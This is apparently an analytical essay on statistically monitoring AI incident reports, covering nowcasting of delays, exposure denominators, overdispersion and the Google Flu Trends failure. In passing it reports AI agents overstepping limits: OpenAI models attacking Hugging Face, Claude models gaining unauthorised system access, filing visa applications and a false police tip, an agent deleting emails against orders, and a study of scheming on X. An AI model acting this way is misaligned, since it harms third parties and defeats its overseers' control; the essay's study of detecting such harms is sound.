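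Comparing periods gives the correct growth rate even if the reports miss most of the harm, as long as the share of harm that gets reported stays the same.

The method works best where both records exist. American companies must report certain self-driving car crashes to the federal road safety agency, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The method gives a 91% probability of "Mitigating".

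The second mileage figure is uncertain because it comes from milestones that Waymo announced and a guess that Waymo accounts for 58.5% of all miles. That share is the average of two figures. Using the higher one, 68%, would make the total about 137 million miles and the rate 7.5, which is still a clear fall. For judging whether crashes are becoming more or less common per mile, this rough division is more useful than the phases that Abraham and colleagues derived from news reports.

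Three other examples were Unclassifiable: data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For the scams, victims' complaints to the FBI suggested that harm was rising, but Mengesha and colleagues couldn't tell how many people the scammers had tried to deceive. By that standard, GitHub stars would also be a poor measure of exposure to deepfakes.

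### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example is Americans seeking support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as a harm if the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them, whether or not the person is later physically harmed.

The incident databases contributed very little evidence. A language model found two matching entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of the number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on users with suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They describe the database counts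 as consistent with a rise in harm, although their procedure calls for abstaining when either period has fewer than three matches.

They therefore estimated both trends from other sources. They calculated that weekly American users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, using ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to chatbots and the share of its users who are American. They multiplied these user numbers by 0.15%, which OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates is the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. To get the number of harmful conversations, they multiplied again by the share of responses that were undesirable, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

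| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the result was classified as "Mitigating". The total number of harmful conversations still rose by two-thirds, which readers can easily miss because of that label.

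### How much depends on OpenAI's figures?

Nearly all of the drop in harm per conversation that Mengesha and colleagues found comes from their assumption that newer models respond better. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a percentage, then divided harm by exposure to get harm per exposure. Exposure cancels, leaving the average of the percentages they started with. The 0.15% has no effect on the result because they used it for both years. The user numbers matter only because they give the later months of 2025 more weight.

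They based that assumption on tests by OpenAI. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's guidelines in 91% of its responses, compared with 77% for the previous version. These figures are close to the 92% and 80% that Mengesha and colleagues used. However, OpenAI warns that it chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million harmful conversations are therefore probably too high. "Undesired" is also broader than failing to discourage self-harm, since it includes any response that doesn't fully comply with the guidelines.

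The 60% for the earlier period affects the result most and is the least certain number. OpenAI's page gives no such figure for GPT-4o, the model most people were using then. It reports that clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If the analysis used only that comparison and assumed no improvement before October 2025, harm per exposure would fall to about 0.8 of its earlier level instead of 0.56. If ChatGPT improved as assumed but the other chatbots, with roughly a third of the traffic, didn't improve at all, it would fall to about 0.7.

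Harm per exposure falls in each of these versions, so the fall is more certain than its size. OpenAI also estimates from real conversations that the rate of undesired responses fell by 65% as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. This is better evidence than a test on hard cases, but OpenAI was measuring its own product. Its clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of responses across the three kinds of conversation it studied, and it cautions that later measurements may not be comparable. Harm could also have risen for some group even though the average fell. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, and some teenagers use companion chatbots made by other companies.

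Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty as probabilities of 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. They assumed that each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5, drew random values within those ranges, and classified each draw. By their formulas, about 82% of the draws are Mitigating, 14% are Escalating and only 4% are too flat to classify. A final adjustment then shifts probability to Unclassifiable when the draws differ in the direction of the trend.

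Those probabilities look more precise than they are. The draws treat errors in harm and in exposure as independent, but an error in the user numbers would change both by the same proportion and mostly cancel. The errors that don't cancel are in the share of undesired responses, and the factor of 2 was only a rough guess at their size.

Even with perfect data, this method couldn't serve as an early alarm. It compares whole years, so it misses a problem that appears in March and ends in June. Mengesha and colleagues also write that it won't identify new ways in which AI causes harm. It is more useful for checking whether growing use explains a rise in reports that someone has already noticed.

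### Counting posts instead of news stories

Both papers are limited by how few incidents reach the news. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, used a source with far more reports. They searched X for posts that included a screenshot of an AI system at work or a link to a conversation with one. They were looking for signs of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its users or developers don't share. They also counted behaviour that was only secretive or only contrary to what people wanted. In one case, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

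A language model reduced 3.4 million posts to 183,420 that might be relevant. A second model scored these from 0 to 9 for how clearly they showed such behaviour, and 895 received 5 or higher. After removing duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues were left with 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. By comparison, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July 2026.

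Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To find out how much of this was just more talk about AI, Shaffer Shane and colleagues also counted the posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold, and the posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI, which rose 1.3-fold. The number of incidents per screened post therefore nearly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%. Dividing incidents by screened posts is much like dividing a hospital's visits for one complaint by all its visits.

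Chance can't plausibly explain the rise. If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, the last month would have had about 111. The actual count was 208 higher, a difference of about 12 standard deviations after allowing for the small number of incidents in the first month. Even if the variance were five times what independent events would give, the difference would still be more than 5 standard deviations.

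The cause of the rise is much less clear. Neither comparison measures exposure, because the number of people who let an AI agent edit their files may grow faster than the number who complain about AI. Users may also have become more likely to post screenshots after seeing those of others attract attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention greater use of agents, better reporting, and a greater tendency of the models to misbehave as possible explanations.

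The count also depends heavily on how a model scored borderline cases. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. The researchers checked the scoring model on 52 posts and found that it agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other, but 52 posts are a small sample for a system that scored more than 183,000. Screenshots can also be fake or leave out the instruction that led to the behaviour. The scoring model was told to mark down doubtful cases, but it usually had access only to the post.

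Of the sources tried so far, these posts are the most similar to calls to a health line, because they are numerous, anyone can make one, and an analyst could collect them within minutes. They averaged two incidents a day in the first month, which is enough for a weekly baseline. The 75 self-driving incidents in more than ten years were too few for one. But to learn whether agents misbehave more often per task, an analyst would also need the number of tasks they perform, which probably only the companies that run them know.

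## How do the delays in AI incident reports differ from those in disease reports?

In Buenos Aires, operators registered each call on the day it came in, and the laboratory result usually followed within a week. After two months, the researchers had enough confirmed cases to fit θI, the number of calls per case. Their method relied on short, fairly stable delays and on a test that eventually showed which suspected cases were real.

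Disease reports can be much slower, as they were for yellow fever in Uganda. But a health agency can usually measure the delay from the dates in its own records and allow for it. An AI incident may become public within a day or after several years, sometimes only because a company decided to search its old logs, and some harms are never confirmed.

### Counting incidents that nobody has reported yet

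Nowcasting means estimating how many events have already happened, including those not yet reported. In its simplest form:

estimated incidents = incidents reported so far ÷ share expected to have been reported by now

An analyst can estimate the total number of incidents from the number known so far, but needs to know how long reports usually take. For example, if 60% of incidents normally become known within a month, and 12 incidents from a month ago are known, the estimated total is 20.

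For self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues described the delays with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a normal distribution. Theirs has a mean (μ) of 2.84 and a standard deviation (σ) of 2.59, so:

share reported within t days = Φ((ln t − 2.84) ÷ 2.59)

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. For 30 days, ln t is 3.40, the value in brackets is 0.22, and Φ is 0.59. The paper doesn't state the unit of μ and σ, but it is probably days, because the paper reports its other delays for self-driving cars in days.

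On this curve the median delay is about 17 days. About 37% of reports arrive within a week, 59% within 30 days and 88% within a year. The mean delay given by Abraham and colleagues is 170 days, ten times the median, because a few reports arrive extremely late. About a quarter of reports are still missing after 90 days, when someone who knew only the median might expect the count to be nearly complete.

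With long delays, it also matters whether an analyst dates incidents by when they happened or by when the reports arrived. If incidents happen at a steady rate, 41% of the reports that arrive in any week concern incidents more than a month old, and 12% concern incidents more than a year old. An alarm based on arrival dates would react partly to these old incidents. Abraham and colleagues avoid this by using the date each incident happened, but the most recent counts are then always too low and need correcting.

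Abraham and colleagues corrected only the last six months of counts, a window meant to cover 95% of the delays in their data. That window is probably too short. Under their fitted curve, only 82% of reports arrive within six months, and it takes more than three years for 95% to arrive. A mean delay of 170 days is also hard to reconcile with 95% of delays being under six months. If the curve is right, about a sixth of incidents from seven months ago are still missing from the count, which gets no correction. The data also exclude the longest delays, because Abraham and colleagues discarded any over five years as invalid.

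Deepfake incidents seem to become known far sooner. Since 2021 the median delay has been one day and the mean 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents were captured within four months. Short delays are plausible for something like a fake video of a politician, which is public as soon as somebody posts it. But the one-day figure probably measures the time until a news article appeared, and editors may take much longer to add the article to the database. In the Taiwanese voice-cloning case, that took about ten weeks. An analyst who counts database entries has to allow for both delays.

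Health agencies have developed more elaborate ways to handle late data. *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements* (Rosato, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that simulates many possible histories of an epidemic and gives more weight to those that match the data. When a late figure arrives, the program simulates the last few days again, so the figure can change the estimates for the day it describes and for every day since. In tests on simulated data, this gave more accurate estimates and fewer false alarms than a standard version. But the program can use only figures that arrive within a window set by the user. Based on the fitted curve, that window would have to be more than three years long to include 95% of self-driving reports.

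### The newest weeks are the least certain

An alarm depends on the last few days or weeks, where the correction is largest. Suppose a type of incident has the same delays as self-driving incidents and normally happens 20 times a week, but happens 40 times one week. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all 40 happen on one day and that the delay curve is exactly right.

| Days since the incidents | Share reported | Incidents reported, on average | Nowcast | Significance of the excess |
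|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5.5 | 40 ± 16 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 37% | 14.6 | 40 ± 8 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 59% | 23.4 | 40 ± 5 | 3.4 |
| 365 | 88% | 35.3 | 40 ± 2 | 4.2 |

The nowcast is right on average from the first day, but at first it is too uncertain to be very useful. The significance in the last column is the excess in reported incidents divided by the square root of the number expected. After a week, an ordinary week's incidents would have produced 7.3 reports, while the unusual week's incidents have produced 14.6. The excess is therefore also 7.3, and the significance is 7.3 ÷ √7.3, or 2.7. It typically passes 3 after about 12 days.

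Nowcasting doesn't make that day come sooner. Dividing by the share of incidents reported so far multiplies the excess and its uncertainty by the same factor, much as dividing by θI did in Buenos Aires. The correction improves the estimate of how many incidents have occurred but doesn't strengthen the evidence that something has changed.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues multiplied the count for the latest month by as much as five. At that limit, each extra incident recorded for the month adds five to the estimate. They note that this hardly affects their main conclusion, which rests on an average over 43 months, of which the last four make up less than 10%. That is reasonable for a study of past data, but a live alarm has to judge the last few weeks on their own.

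### When the delay itself changes

The table also assumes that delays stay the same. Suppose the database gains a second editor, and half of all incidents now appear within a week instead of 37%. An ordinary week with 20 incidents then produces 10 reports after seven days. Correcting these with the old curve gives an estimate of 27. The excess is only about one standard deviation, too small to cross a threshold of 3. But it would recur every week, and a CUSUM with the settings used earlier (k = 0.5, h = 4) would raise a false alarm after about nine weeks. If editors became slower, the estimates would be too low and could hide a real rise.

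Delays in AI incident reports seem to have changed a great deal. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often entered the record several years after they happened, whereas the median delay since 2021 is one day. Abraham and colleagues leave methods for handling delays that change over time to future work.

Part of this apparent improvement may exist only because the data end in September 2025. A deepfake fraud from 2024 that comes to light in 2029 can't appear in them, so recent incidents can only have short recorded delays. If self-driving delays always followed the fitted curve, an analyst who looked only at incidents from the past year would find a median of about 8 days instead of 17. Statisticians can correct for this, but they would have to wait more than five years to learn what share of incidents takes more than five years to surface.

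### Incidents found in old logs

Nowcasting assumes that events not yet reported will be reported at roughly the usual pace, but some are discovered only because somebody looks for them.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked its systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk by OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating its own models' activity inside its infrastructure. The next day, while in contact with Hugging Face, it realised that its models were the attackers, and it announced this on 21 July. OpenAI later traced related activity by its models back to May, and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs.

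Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

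According to SecurityWeek, even this search missed a batch of records that Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for an outside investigator. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January.

In October Anthropic disclosed cases of a different kind, in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried that one of the company's models had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

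| Event | When it happened | When the company found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models | July, with related activity from May | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| First three Anthropic incidents | Earliest in April | By 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August or later | 9 September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 9 October |

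Most of the delay in the Anthropic cases came before the company knew about the incidents. The May visa application went unnoticed for about four months, and Anthropic then told the State Department within about two weeks. A rule that requires prompt notification can shorten only the time between discovery and notification.

The recipients couldn't have reported the incidents sooner. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes another of the forms, a made-up tip dated 18 July about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam. The police had the tip for 83 days before the disclosure, but they had no indication that an AI model had written it. They called the delay "unacceptable".

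These delays depend on when the company searches, so no smooth curve describes them. One search can uncover events from April and July on the same day. Until somebody searches, the number of such events reported and the share reported are both zero, so dividing one by the other gives no estimate of the total. Even where reports arrive at the usual pace, having none yet is weak evidence of safety. If 37% of incidents become known within a week and none from a week ago is known, the expected number of incidents from that time could still be as high as 8 (the upper 95% limit).

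Searches also cluster, because one company's disclosure prompts others to look. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's announcement. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If a database recorded even a small fraction of these by disclosure date, incidents would appear to rise sharply in autumn 2026, although many might have happened months earlier.

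Prosecutions and lawsuits can have a similar effect. On a single day, the Taiwanese indictments revealed several years of alleged fraud. If a law firm files ten complaints at once about harms spread over two years, the timing reflects the firm's preparation more than the dates of the harms.

Log searches have an advantage over other kinds of report because the company knows how many records it searched. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A newspaper story rarely gives such a total. If a company kept its logs and searched them every month, it would also know the longest likely delay for any event the search can recognise.

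But many harms leave no clear trace in a company's logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It adds that companies may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people, so those affected would have to report them. A monitor would need complaints as well as logs to catch these harms, but complaints alone would have missed the three incidents that Anthropic found in July.

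### What if the model has already been replaced?

A report about a harmful chatbot may arrive after the company has withdrawn the version involved. Suppose a version is in use for 90 days, its incidents are spread evenly over that time, and reports take as long as they do for self-driving cars. About 60% of its incidents would be known on the day the company replaced it, and it would take nearly four more months for 80% to be known. If the company replaces its model every three months, it would have replaced the next version by then too.

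The January incident at Anthropic involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It became public in September, after Anthropic had already disclosed an incident with a later model, Opus 4.7.

Late reports can also distort the new model's record. Many articles and complaints name only the product, such as ChatGPT, and not the model version. An analyst who dates these reports by when they arrive may attribute the old version's harm to the new one. The new version's count would then start too high and fall as late reports about the old version stopped arriving, so the new version might seem to be getting safer even if its rate of harm never changed.

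Replacing a model also makes the baseline less reliable. Alvarez and colleagues advised refitting their coefficients after any major change in testing, and replacing a model is arguably a bigger change. The old baseline may not suit the new model, but building another takes weeks or months of new reports, many of which arrive after the next replacement.

Reports about a withdrawn model are still useful because its successor may share the fault, and people may still run the old version if the company released it for download. A company can also rerun an old model if it has kept the model and a record of the conversation, much as a laboratory can retest a stored blood sample when a new test becomes available.

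### No test for the cause

Deaths linked to chatbots raise a harder problem than late confirmation, because no test may ever show whether the chatbot contributed. The Buenos Aires equation can be written for such harms:

reports = background + (θI × harms caused by the chatbot)

Alvarez and colleagues could fit θI because they had confirmed cases. Nobody knows the true number of AI harms, so an excess of 10 reports could mean 20 harms if half of all harms lead to a report, or 1,000 if one in a hundred does. Collecting more reports doesn't show which is right.

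Investigating some cases thoroughly wouldn't necessarily help either, because investigators usually learn of a case from a report. If they confirm only reported harms, every confirmed harm has at least one report, and the fitted θI will be 1 or more even if most harms go unreported. The ministry in Buenos Aires partly avoided this problem because laboratories also confirmed cases in people who had never phoned, for example through door-to-door testing in Villa Azul.

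An alarm can still work without θI, since the significance of an excess barely depends on it. But the background must then come from past reports, so any harm already occurring becomes part of the baseline. Suppose newspapers report 20 deaths a month among a chatbot's users, and the chatbot has contributed to 5 of them every month since its release. The baseline is 20, the excess is zero, and no alarm goes off. The Buenos Aires method could detect a steady level of disease because its fit had separated background calls from calls due to cases. Without confirmed harms, an alarm can detect a change in the rate of harm, but not a rate that has been too high from the beginning.

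It is also hard to check how well an alarm for AI incidents performs. New York's health department knew which outbreaks its alarms had missed only because it had learned of them from other sources. If an alarm about chatbots and suicide went off and investigators couldn't establish the cause of any death, they couldn't count the alarm as true or false.

The problem is less serious for actions that leave a record. A log can show that a model submitted a visa application about as conclusively as a swab can show an infection. Self-driving cars have a mandatory record of collisions, so someone could fit θI for them. But the fit would be poor, because the AI Incident Database's monthly counts barely rose and fell with the number of collisions.

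Even with a perfect log, analysts have to agree on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, including when an incident begins and ends and whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. Anthropic counted six test runs as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same organisation. The 20 visa applications could be one incident or 20, which would change θI by a factor of 20. The choice also changes the delay. Counted as one incident that began in May, the applications took more than four months to become public, but counted separately, 19 of the 20 took between five and ten weeks.

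Investigators may also change the cause they assign to an incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". An analyst who counted security breaches and misaligned behaviour separately would have had to move the incident from one count to the other and recalculate both baselines, weeks after everyone agreed that it had happened.

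## What happens when the number and habits of the people who report change?

Alvarez and colleagues could multiply one background rate by each district's population because neither was likely to change much in two months. Quilmes had about the same population in June 2020 as in May, and as long as calls to the phone line could get through, people with a cough probably kept calling about as readily as before. Both assumptions are much weaker for AI. A chatbot can gain 100 million users in a few months, and one widely reported lawsuit can make many of them more likely to complain.

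### Three causes of the same rise

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a week with a chatbot, 20 in every million harm the user, and one harmed user in ten complains. That makes 200 harms and 20 complaints a week. Another 30 complaints a week would arrive even if the chatbot harmed nobody.

Expected reports are exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity, plus background, so doubling any of the first three adds the same 20 reports:

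| | Conversations (millions) | Harms per million | Share reported | Background | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 10 | 20 | 10% | 30 | 50 |
| Twice as much use | 20 | 20 | 10% | 30 | 70 |
| Twice as harmful | 10 | 40 | 10% | 30 | 70 |
| Users twice as ready to report | 10 | 20 | 20% | 30 | 70 |

No threshold can separate the last three rows, because their counts are identical. In practice, extra use or publicity may raise the count more than extra harm does, because use and publicity can also raise the background. If twice as many users make twice as many complaints of every kind, the expected count is 100.

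An analyst needs other data to separate the causes. The company's usage figures would show whether conversations had doubled. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 20 harmful ones in an ordinary week and about 40 if the chatbot had become twice as harmful, however many people used it or complained. The analyst could measure how often harmed users report by asking them whether they had told anyone. If 200 were surveyed before the rise in reports and 200 after it, an increase from 10% to 20% in the share who had told someone would be about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

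Companies could collect all of this, but outsiders usually have only the reports and perhaps a rough figure for use.

### Users who arrive within months

ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. The number doubled about every nine months. If background complaints grew in proportion to users, 30 a week in January 2025 would have become 85 by December. An alarm with its baseline still set at 30 would show an excess of 10 standard errors, even if the chatbot was no more harmful and each user was no more likely to complain.

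A baseline taken from the last four weeks would keep up with this growth fairly well. But it would also hide any harm that grew at the same pace, just as short baselines hide slow outbreaks.

Dividing the number of reports by the number of users is better, provided someone publishes the number of users and the new users resemble the old ones. Either condition can fail. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over 2024 and 2025, so its figures cover a shrinking part of the market. Mengesha and colleagues found that police facial recognition searches at one company doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the latest survey of how many American cities used the technology was from 2020.

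New products have no earlier period to compare with. Meta released Muse, a system for AI agents, in September 2026. By mid-October it had more than four million users, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no usage figure. Matias and Zhang point out that the developers of these models have trouble observing incidents, and recommend collecting reports from everyone involved in deploying a model. Deepfakes present the same difficulty, because users copied the main face-swapping programs thousands of times and each copy works without the original developer.

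### Harms that never become AI reports

Reporting propensity is the product of several probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and pass it on, and then the report must be picked up by a database and judged relevant. If each of these six steps let through half of the cases that reached it, about 1.6% of harms would end up in the database. If people then learned to recognise AI's part every time, the number of entries would double with no change in harm.

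Fraud victims find it hard to recognise when AI was involved. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. Yet about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Many of those scams may have involved no AI, but a victim who never suspected that a face or voice was fake wouldn't have known to mention AI.

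Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose by half from 2024 to 2025. If 4.8% of victims complained in 2024, a rise to 7.3% in 2025 would explain the whole increase without any more fraud.

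Attackers are even less likely to report what they do, and Mengesha and colleagues write that "failed attacks go unreported." Verizon, an American telecommunications company, collects breach data from investigators, insurers and police. In its 2026 report, about 96% of the incidents at large financial firms were successful breaches. Attackers almost certainly fail more often than this suggests. Firms probably deal with most failed attacks themselves, so the data show some of the harm but hardly any of the exposure to attacks.

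Breaches at these firms also fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches at financial firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in who supplied Verizon with data. An analyst who didn't know about the suppliers might have concluded that large banks had become much safer.

The law can also change who reports. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced models, gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting incidents. They recommend making reports easier to file.

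### One event, many reports

Few people submit reports to the AI Incident Database compared with the millions who use AI. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study, it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts. If a few busy contributors switched to keyword alerts, the count could rise noticeably.

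A single event can also produce many articles. The 75 self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied had 565 reports, an average of 7.5 each, and the 296 deepfake incidents had 1,114, an average of 3.8 each. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later may become a second entry.

Counting articles instead of incidents can reverse the apparent trend. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents rose by about 44% every 37 months, while counts based on report dates fell. Perhaps journalists wrote less about each crash as crashes became familiar.

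Copies also make counts vary far more than independent events would. Abraham and colleagues report a variance 12 to 14 times the mean. That range seems to apply to articles counted by publication date, because the ratio was only 1.2 when they counted self-driving incidents by event date. For deepfake incidents, it was 1.85 after adjusting for trend, exposure and search interest.

Overdispersion like this makes the threshold of a Poisson alarm lower than it looks:

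real threshold = nominal threshold ÷ √(variance ÷ mean)

| What the analyst counts | Variance ÷ mean | Real height of a threshold of 3 | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 1 | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| Self-driving incidents | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| Deepfake incidents | 1.85 | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Articles | 12 | 0.87 | 19% |

The last column assumes a normal distribution, which is only a rough guide for such small counts, but a simple check gives a similar result. The 565 articles on self-driving incidents average 4.4 a month, so a Poisson threshold would be 10.7. Two incidents with the usual 7.5 articles each would exceed it, and at the average rate, two or more incidents would fall in the same month by chance about one month in eight. A single crash with eleven articles would also exceed the threshold.

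Multiple articles about the same incident could alone explain most of the variance-to-mean ratio of 12. If incidents were independent and each produced exactly 7.5 articles in the same month, the variance of the monthly article count would be 7.5 times the mean. If the number of articles per incident varied around that average with a standard deviation of about 6, the ratio would be 12.

An analyst could keep counting articles and raise the threshold to 26 a month, but the alarm would then catch only very large changes. Counting incidents is much better, although someone has to decide which articles describe the same event. Incidents can also depend on each other. After a death linked to a chatbot makes headlines, journalists may look for others, and each one they find is a real, separate incident.

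### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate influenza from web searches one to two weeks before official figures came out. Those figures came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness. Google compared the weekly history of 50 million common searches with the CDC's data and selected the 45 that matched best, according to *Social media*, a review of online outbreak surveillance. It then fitted:

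log-odds(share of visits) = a + b × log-odds(share of searches)

The log-odds of a share p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Google didn't know whether any particular searcher was ill, so its estimate depended on sick people continuing to search for the same things and on healthy people searching for them no more than usual.

In the 2007–08 season, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's regional figures. They followed influenza itself less closely. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* compared them with laboratory tests over five seasons and found a correlation of 0.72, while the CDC's figures on doctor visits had a correlation of 0.85 with the same tests.

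When a new influenza virus reached the United States in spring 2009, Flu Trends underestimated it. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the correlation with doctor visits fell to 0.29 in the first wave, even with two weeks of especially heavy news coverage left out. Nearly half of the search volume in the model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than the number of doctor visits suggested. The virus also arrived outside the usual season, when sick people may use different search terms.

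Google then chose about 160 searches, most of them more directly related to influenza. The new model had a correlation of 0.95 with the first wave, but Google had used data from that wave to build it. The official figures may have shifted too. Cook and colleagues mention some evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic.

The larger error, this time an overestimate, came in the winter of 2012–13. For the week of 13 January, Flu Trends estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for influenza-like illness, while the CDC reported 4.52%. Flu Trends also put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

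Google's engineers blamed heavy news coverage of influenza, which they said led worried people to search for it (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, *Google Disease Trends*). The system's detector removed sudden jumps in searches, but Google had designed it for news stories that affected searches for three to seven days, and that winter the extra searches lasted all season. Google had already seen publicity change searches in 2008, when the New York Times printed one of the model's search terms and searches for that term rose immediately. Google kept the rest of the list secret.

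In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) doubted that news coverage was the main cause of Flu Trends' overestimates. Its estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the coverage Google blamed, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They also thought it unlikely that there was more coverage in 2012–13 than during the 2009 pandemic, when Flu Trends did not overestimate by a comparable amount. They suspected Google's changes to its search engine. If a search page starts to suggest influenza to people who type "fever", more of them will search for influenza, even if no more of them are ill.

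Both causes may have contributed, but the evidence doesn't show how much each did. In terms of the equation, the 2009 failure looks like a fall in reporting propensity among the sick, and the 2012–13 failure looks at least partly like a rise in background.

Google responded by giving less weight to searches made during heavy news coverage and changing how it fitted the model. The next season's estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was about 30% too high. Lazer and colleagues warned that if heavy coverage coincided with a severe epidemic, such a correction would discount searches by people who really were ill.

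Combining the searches with CDC data at least two weeks old and with Flu Trends' recent errors worked better. When Lazer and colleagues did this, the average error fell from 0.21 to 0.09 percentage points. One season was too short to establish the improvement nationally, but the improvement was statistically significant across the country's ten regions.

Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, but influenza searches were misleading again during the COVID-19 pandemic. They peaked at about the same time as searches for COVID-19, with no matching peak in reported influenza-like illness, according to *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*.

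People could see that Flu Trends was wrong, and could correct its estimates, because the CDC published its own figures soon afterwards. Nobody publishes a count of deepfake fraud or chatbot-related deaths two weeks later, so a monitor for those harms could be wrong by a factor of two for years without anyone being able to show it.

### What drug regulators do without a denominator

Drug regulators receive voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. They often don't know how many people take a drug, and they rarely know what share of side effects people report.

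Publicity can greatly change that share. In 2007, the manufacturer of a brand of thyroid tablet sold in New Zealand changed the inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient the same. After the press and television covered patients' complaints, reports about the brand rose from less than one a year to more than a thousand in 18 months. Following the television coverage, patients reported more of the symptoms that the broadcasts had mentioned.

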